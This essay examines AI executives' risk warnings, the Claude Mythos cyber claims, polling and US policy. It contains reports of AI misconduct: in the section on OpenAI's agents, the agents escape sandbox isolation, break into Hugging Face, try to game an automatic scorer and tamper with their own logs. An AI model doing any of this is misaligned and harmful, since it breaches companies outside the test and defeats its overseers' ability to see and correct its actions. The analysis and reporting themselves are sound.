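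The forecast about biology is the hardest to score. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. A year later Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones. If nobody has used AI to make a biological weapon, that could be because the models aren't good enough or because the safeguards work.

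A fair assessment includes reassurances as well as warnings. Around 2015, Hassabis said that any AI worth worrying about was many decades away. That remark has held up less well than most of these warnings, because eleven years later he was asking for compulsory tests of frontier models.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

People who remembered GPT-2 had reason to be sceptical on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software, as would more than 40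 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting software flaws than at finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete attack by morning. The company had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

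Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were difficult to verify, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each document. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its code to check that the company hasn't altered the text since April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing evidence afterwards, but readers still had to take the importance of the hidden flaws on trust.

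### Who called it marketing

Altman was the most prominent critic. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that warning about the model while restricting it was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested some people in technology used safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a smaller group.

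Altman, the head of OpenAI, was thus making the hype charge that critics had often made against him. He also had a competing product. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* on April 16, a few days before reports of his remark appeared, that OpenAI had introduced its own highly capable cybersecurity model. His joke treats $100 million as the price of a bomb shelter, but that was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. Participants would have to pay once the credits ran out, however, so Anthropic did have something to sell. Altman's comparison also doesn't deny that the danger was real.

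Independent critics had less to gain. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that journalists had uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. The technology writer Om Malik thought the name Mythos was revealing, observing in On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) that a mythos is a story people receive rather than verify. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) complained that Anthropic had given no steps for reproducing its results, though it was expanding the project and had filed to go public. The assessment advised companies to buy flaw-finding wherever it was cheapest, arguing that public models could match the showcase results at low cost.

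Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was able to check Mythos's findings himself. Curl is a free program for transferring data, installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars and televisions. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. His team spent several hours on them and confirmed only one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easier flaws were gone, but Mythos had evidently missed some that remained. Curl's June release fixed 18 security flaws, six of them found by the security company AISLE, according to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*.

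Stenberg's evidence counts against Anthropic's marketing but supports its warning fairly well. He wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws, and that anyone with time could now find them. Reports to curl were better than ever and arriving at twice the rate of 2025. He was working such long hours on them that his wife was worried. In the autumn, he announced another 22 flaws, including the first high-severity one since 2023, but didn't say how people had found them.

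### What the testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell Mythos, tested the model's hacking ability. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute called this "a step up", but warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so it couldn't say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended one.

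A newer version did better in May. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed the network takeover in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW tested Mythos with ten experts and called it "a major advance", but also saw limits.

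Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That is evidence against Schneier's view, at least if his comparison includes Anthropic's earlier models.

Anthropic's claims about how serious the flaws were have held up less well. In April, its contractors gave 89 percent of 198 flaws exactly the same severity rating as Claude. By May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. Of these, 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved the rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Among findings that both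 Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The samples differ, but reviewers with weaker ties to Anthropic have tended to rate the flaws as less severe.

Garrity, whose employer sells data on security flaws, also counted only 202 fixes listed in the ledger out of 26,153 claimed findings. Anthropic reported 421 on its dashboard. Most of the claimed findings therefore remain unconfirmed, though they may still be real, because volunteers have to check and repair them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

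The American government took the danger seriously enough to freeze Fable 5 and Mythos in June. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had raised the alarm about Fable's safeguards, and that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The freeze shows that officials believed the models were dangerous, but that belief might have come partly from Anthropic's own warnings. The British tests are better evidence because the testers measured the model themselves.

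This evidence refutes the claim that Anthropic invented the danger to sell Mythos. The evidence is strongest that Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out attacks. It is more doubtful that Mythos was better at finding flaws, and Anthropic overrated many of the flaws it found. But the warning could be true and still be hype. Schneier could be right that Glasswing was brilliant publicity even if every number in the announcement was correct.

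### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

Three months after Altman's joke, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in what OpenAI (2026) called "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well AI can turn software flaws into attacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the safeguards it uses in public products. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found an unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network and used it to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face.

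The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on tasks, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers as legitimately found. OpenAI had first thought they were after the test's answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce those. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

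OpenAI didn't notice for a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It discovered its agents' role on July 20.

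This seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had to admit that its monitoring was inadequate. But its first account also advertised the models, mentioning their "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraging security teams to apply for access.

The incident supports two warnings. The first is that AI can break into a real company, which the British simulations had left uncertain, although Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack. The second is that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for. OpenAI had told these agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face or hide what they were doing. However, the conditions were unusual. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a huge amount of time to work on problems that might be impossible, and the models its customers use normally run with safeguards on.

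### From break-ins to extinction

In September Amodei used the incident to argue for slowing AI development. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm, with motives no better than those in the incident, could cause a catastrophe. The last forecast in the table follows from this argument. He thought such a swarm might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is specific, but it is about what a swarm could do, so a 2027 without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

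His argument depends on whether agents will still misbehave this way when they are much more capable. They may, because OpenAI says its training still misses some methods of cheating. But companies also learn from accidents, and OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and isolated the models it is testing more strictly. Incidents like this one would occur if the industry were on its way to losing control of AI, but they might also occur if it were slowly learning to keep control.

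The July cyberattack is much stronger evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks than that AI will cause human extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone put the probability of extinction from AI at 10 percent before July. They think an incident like this would happen with probability 0.9 if AI is going to cause extinction and 0.6 if it isn't. The incident should then raise their estimate to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent. Someone who in June thought extinction was unlikely could reasonably still think so in August.

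The companies also help determine whether their warnings come true. Amodei's main example of undeniable evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic built, and Claude helped to fulfil his forecast about Anthropic's code. An executive who predicts that AI will soon be able to hack banks may be predicting what their own company will build. Anthropic usually answers that others would have built such models anyway, and the fact that other companies' models approached Mythos within months gives this some support. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test of how dangerous they were.

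## Whom have these replies persuaded?

An audience can believe an executive is sincere but reject his warning, or believe the warning but reject the rule he wants. The American public, the White House and the industry's critics have each accepted different parts of the executives' case. It is often hard to tell how much the executives' replies contributed, because people heard them in the same months as the news about Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face.

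### What the public believes

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent said the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter gave neither answer.

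Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". That is an overstatement, since only half believed the leaders, but believers outnumbered cynics by about two to one. The marketing answer describes the hype charge. We can infer little from the result about the capture charge, because someone who thinks an executive is sincere may also think he wants rules that protect his company.

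The survey also began within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Coxon had said the fear inside the companies was real, and he had less to gain from saying so than his former employers did. Some respondents may have believed him rather than the executives.

Other pollsters asked about trust, danger and regulation in the same few weeks. The table draws on The Express Tribune's report, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

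| Question, in substance | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Public First, September 13–15 | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
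| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, September | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | Navigator Research, October 1–5 | More 66%, less 12% |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

About half of adults think the leaders mean what they say, but only 24 percent have even some trust in them. Even if everyone who trusts the leaders also thinks they are sincere, roughly a quarter of adults would still believe the warnings are sincere and have little or no trust in the people giving them. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different polls. The two views are consistent, because believing that executives really fear their technology doesn't give people more reason to trust them with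 it.

Most Americans also accept that there is some danger, though they may not have learned it from executives. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, in which 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Public First's 63 percent in September was for a much weaker opinion, that there is a moderate risk of extinction, so it doesn't mean that belief more than doubled over the summer.

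Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said it would do more harm, little changed from March, although Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slowdown had come in between. People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33 percent). Executives have warned about both, but their warnings about losing control of AI seem to have frightened people less.

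The public agrees with the executives on regulation and goes further than many politicians. Navigator found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more regulation, and that overall support had risen six points since December 2025. But 60 percent already wanted it that December, months before Mythos, so the events of 2026 can account for only a small part of the support. People who want "more regulation" could also mean a law with exemptions for small companies or one without.

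The public is much less keen on the companies themselves. Navigator's respondents most trusted experts from outside the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Nearly three in four people told Reuters/Ipsos in September that technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). The executives' sacrifices have mostly failed to win over the general public, if that was their purpose.

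Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons may be a small exception. When Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* let Americans describe AI companies in their own words, several praised Anthropic for the refusal. A 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey thought many of the companies were trying to do good, so she would probably not be surprised to learn that their executives were sincere. But she expected the companies to cut corners on safety because "profit is their bottom line".

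### The "crisis of trust"

In August 2026 Amodei blamed the public's hostility on a decades-old "crisis of trust" rather than on his warnings. In the passage that Willison reproduces, Amodei added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that this was "totally on us". Ma reports that he also blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than his essays do.

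Amodei is probably right that a cheerful advertising campaign would not help much. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked voters how much they trusted government and technology leaders who said AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, and concluded that voters were suspicious of leaders who say everything is fine. YouGov interviewed Americans about what they would tell AI companies and found they wanted the companies to earn trust through proof rather than hype. This fits Amodei's remark that curing cancer would work better than promising to cure it.

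Old suspicions can't be the whole explanation, though. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Subgroup figures vary more than national ones, but a drop that large suggests that something recent had reduced young people's trust. The cause could as easily have been fear for their jobs as talk of extinction.

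Amodei also claimed that a company loses no credibility by being honest about risks rather than ignoring them. The Gallup figures give him some support, because trust rose gradually between 2023 and 2025, after he, Altman and Hassabis signed the statement about extinction. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also gives him some support. Despite the warnings in September 2026, 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. Part of that change may be sampling error, and people had also heard good news about AI.

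None of these polls compares an executive who warns with one who keeps quiet. An experiment could do that by giving people the same text under different names, as psychologists did in the 1960s with the prosecutor and the criminal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a simpler study, which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, about their views of the risk before and after the event. This can show whether a discussion changes minds, but it can't show how much the speaker's identity mattered, because everyone heard the same speakers. People who choose to attend a talk about AI and extinction may also be easier to persuade than most.

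A better experiment would randomly attribute the same warning to Amodei, a university scientist or an engineer who had resigned. The researchers could then tell half the people in each group about the exemptions in SB 53, or about Anthropic's six-week training delay, and measure whether they believed the speaker more than the other half did. That would test the effect of the replies, which the polls can't do.

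### The White House changed its policy, but not because of the replies

In October 2025 the administration's AI advisers were openly hostile to the warnings. The same week Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, his colleague Sriram Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Eight months later the government froze Anthropic's strongest models and asked OpenAI to delay wide release of GPT-5.6.

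By September 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days and had reviewed OpenAI's Astra. Later that month companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

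The order of events suggests that the executives' replies did little to change policy. Amodei explained the SB 53 exemption in October 2025, and Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of wanting a permit system the following March. Policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and Amazon warned about Fable's safeguards in June. Officials were reacting to what Mythos could do and to a fault in Fable's safeguards, neither of which had anything to do with Amodei's sincerity.

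The warnings probably mattered more than the defence of them. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos was dangerous before anyone outside the company could confirm it, and officials would have had less reason to act if they had thought this was only marketing. But they then used their powers against Anthropic, which cannot have been the result it wanted.

A change of staff may also have helped. Sacks, who had been the most prominent accuser in the White House, had left his post by the time of the June restrictions. He had not changed his mind, and he opposed them. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he recalled that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and warned that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril".

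The administration also accepted only part of what the executives were saying. Officials evidently believe AI models can be dangerous hacking tools, but Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit. The administration still makes the capture charge, and it reportedly treated the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to shield themselves from competition.

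The review may even favour incumbents more than a published rule would. According to Axios, the White House does not plan to release the framework, so companies outside the process have to guess what it contains. OpenAI now knows more about what a review involves than a start-up that has never been through one. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". He has an interest in predictable rules, but a newcomer would too.

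Congress has been slower. Altman told Axios that after his 2023 testimony he had expected it to pass a basic framework for advanced AI, but it has not. Some members do accept the warnings. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most respondents thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

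### Rivals and old opponents

Sacks has not changed his position on regulation, but his disagreement with Amodei is narrower than the insults suggest. Kahn reports that after Amodei's August post, Sacks wrote that Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks therefore assumes that the technology is extremely powerful and that Amodei is sincere about it. They disagree about whether a regulator would reduce or increase the concentration of power.

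Yann LeCun conceded in 2023 that some executives were genuinely worried. Most of these replies came later, so they can't have persuaded him of that. He kept making the capture charge. In November 2025 Senator Chris Murphy urgently called for regulation in response to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. LeCun told him on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get rid of open-source models.

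Marc Andreessen's firm has not softened either, judging by the group it backed against the Illinois audit bill in 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has also been consistent. At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina in September, he warned against messages driven by fear and said the worst outcome would be being "left behind". Axios noticed many of the ministers nodding, which is weak evidence that the warnings have not won over every government. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes fear of AI as largely an American phenomenon, citing a Stanford report in which over 80 percent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

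Elon Musk did change sides, at least in public. In October 2025 he endorsed, in a single word, Sacks's attack on one of Anthropic's defenders. Eleven months later he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He had been warning about AI since 2014, so nobody needed to convince him of the danger. By then his own company also trailed Anthropic and stood to gain if the leader slowed down.

Altman's position is the least clear. At the G20 meeting he told Axios that "doomerism" was really bad when people used it "for the sake of trying to have more power, control or enforce a worldview". He named nobody, but he probably meant Anthropic. In April he had accused it of fear-based marketing and suggested that some people used safety as an excuse to keep AI in few hands. In effect he was making the capture charge against a competitor, though Axios pointed out in the same article that critics make it against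 OpenAI as well.

Altman added that blind optimism was also bad, and described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists". That position is reasonable, but it gives listeners no way to tell honest alarm from the kind he condemned. In the same interview he asked people to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon, and to think about what they would do to society. This gives Andrew Ng a strong example of a warning that is also an advertisement. Later that month, Altman endorsed Amodei's slowdown. He may have thought that a competitor with bad motives had a good idea, which is a coherent view, but he has not said so.

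### People who accept part of the case

Dave Karpf, the critic of technology manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should have authority over the rules. "I believe he has a conscience", Karpf wrote in September 2026, adding that he could not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thought Amodei put his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather the government enforce existing laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

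Karpf also doubted that anyone could read Amodei's essay neutrally. He expected people who think Amodei is a good man to find it responsible, and people who think he is a huckster to find more hucksterism. If Karpf is right, Amodei's replies mostly confirm what each reader already thought.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, accepts the case for rules without relying on Amodei's sincerity. He repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he notes that SB 53 has made this less true. He concedes much of the critics' argument about fixed costs, but thinks the public is still better off with food safety rules than without them.

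Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave the companies warmer support. In October 2025 he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to develop AI safely. He acknowledged that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, and he sat on Microsoft's board. Nolan's account shows that Hoffman posted this before Amodei published his statement about the SB 53 exemption. Hoffman is therefore a poor example of someone whom that reply persuaded.

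A few people have taken the executives' honesty as a reason for fewer rules. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios in March 2026 that America was slow to regulate but had plenty of "intellectual honesty" from its chief executives. He said this honesty might make up for missing guardrails without slowing corporate growth. Keary believes the warnings are sincere but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Amodei, who wants the law to bind companies whether or not their leaders are honest.

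### Which replies do opponents answer?

Opponents have engaged with some replies much more than others. The table gives the main examples from 2023 to 2026, which are too few for a reliable count.

| Reply | Critics who took it up | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| We gave the same warnings before there was money in it | Hardly any | LeCun granted that some executives were sincere, but still opposed their rules |
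| The rules exempt small firms | WIRED's reporter, California trade groups and, indirectly, Sacks | Some start-ups will outgrow the exemption; small developers may be dangerous too; any agency will cause queues |
| Silence would be better for business | Baker, CNN's writer | The warnings do hurt the industry, so stop; or they are really advertisements |
| We have paid for our caution | Calvin, Mowshowitz, Häggström | The sacrifices were too small, or the company had other reasons for them |
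| Events have borne us out | Schneier, Stenberg, Garrity | Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do |

People who already fear AI examine the sacrifices most closely. Calvin and Häggström think the danger is real and want to know whether Anthropic is doing enough about it. Sacks and Andreessen have little reason to study Anthropic's training delays or what Amodei believed in 2016, because they would object to a licensing agency even if Amodei's motives were entirely good.

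Critics have less excuse for ignoring the exemptions, the only reply that directly addresses the capture charge. In July 2026 Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, attacked Amodei in the Washington Examiner, writing that Anthropic could afford complex compliance frameworks but a "ten-person start-up cannot". He didn't mention that the framework Anthropic had proposed the month before would almost certainly place no duties on a company that small. Miller's argument about open-weight models was stronger, because an exemption based on a company's size may not help once a model nears the frontier.

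Sacks at least gave a reason why exemptions would not be enough, which was that a regulator could still delay the companies it did cover. He also pointed out that Amodei's long post never directly addressed Gavin Baker's story about Anthropic becoming the only private company in the world, which Anthropic's communications chief had denied.
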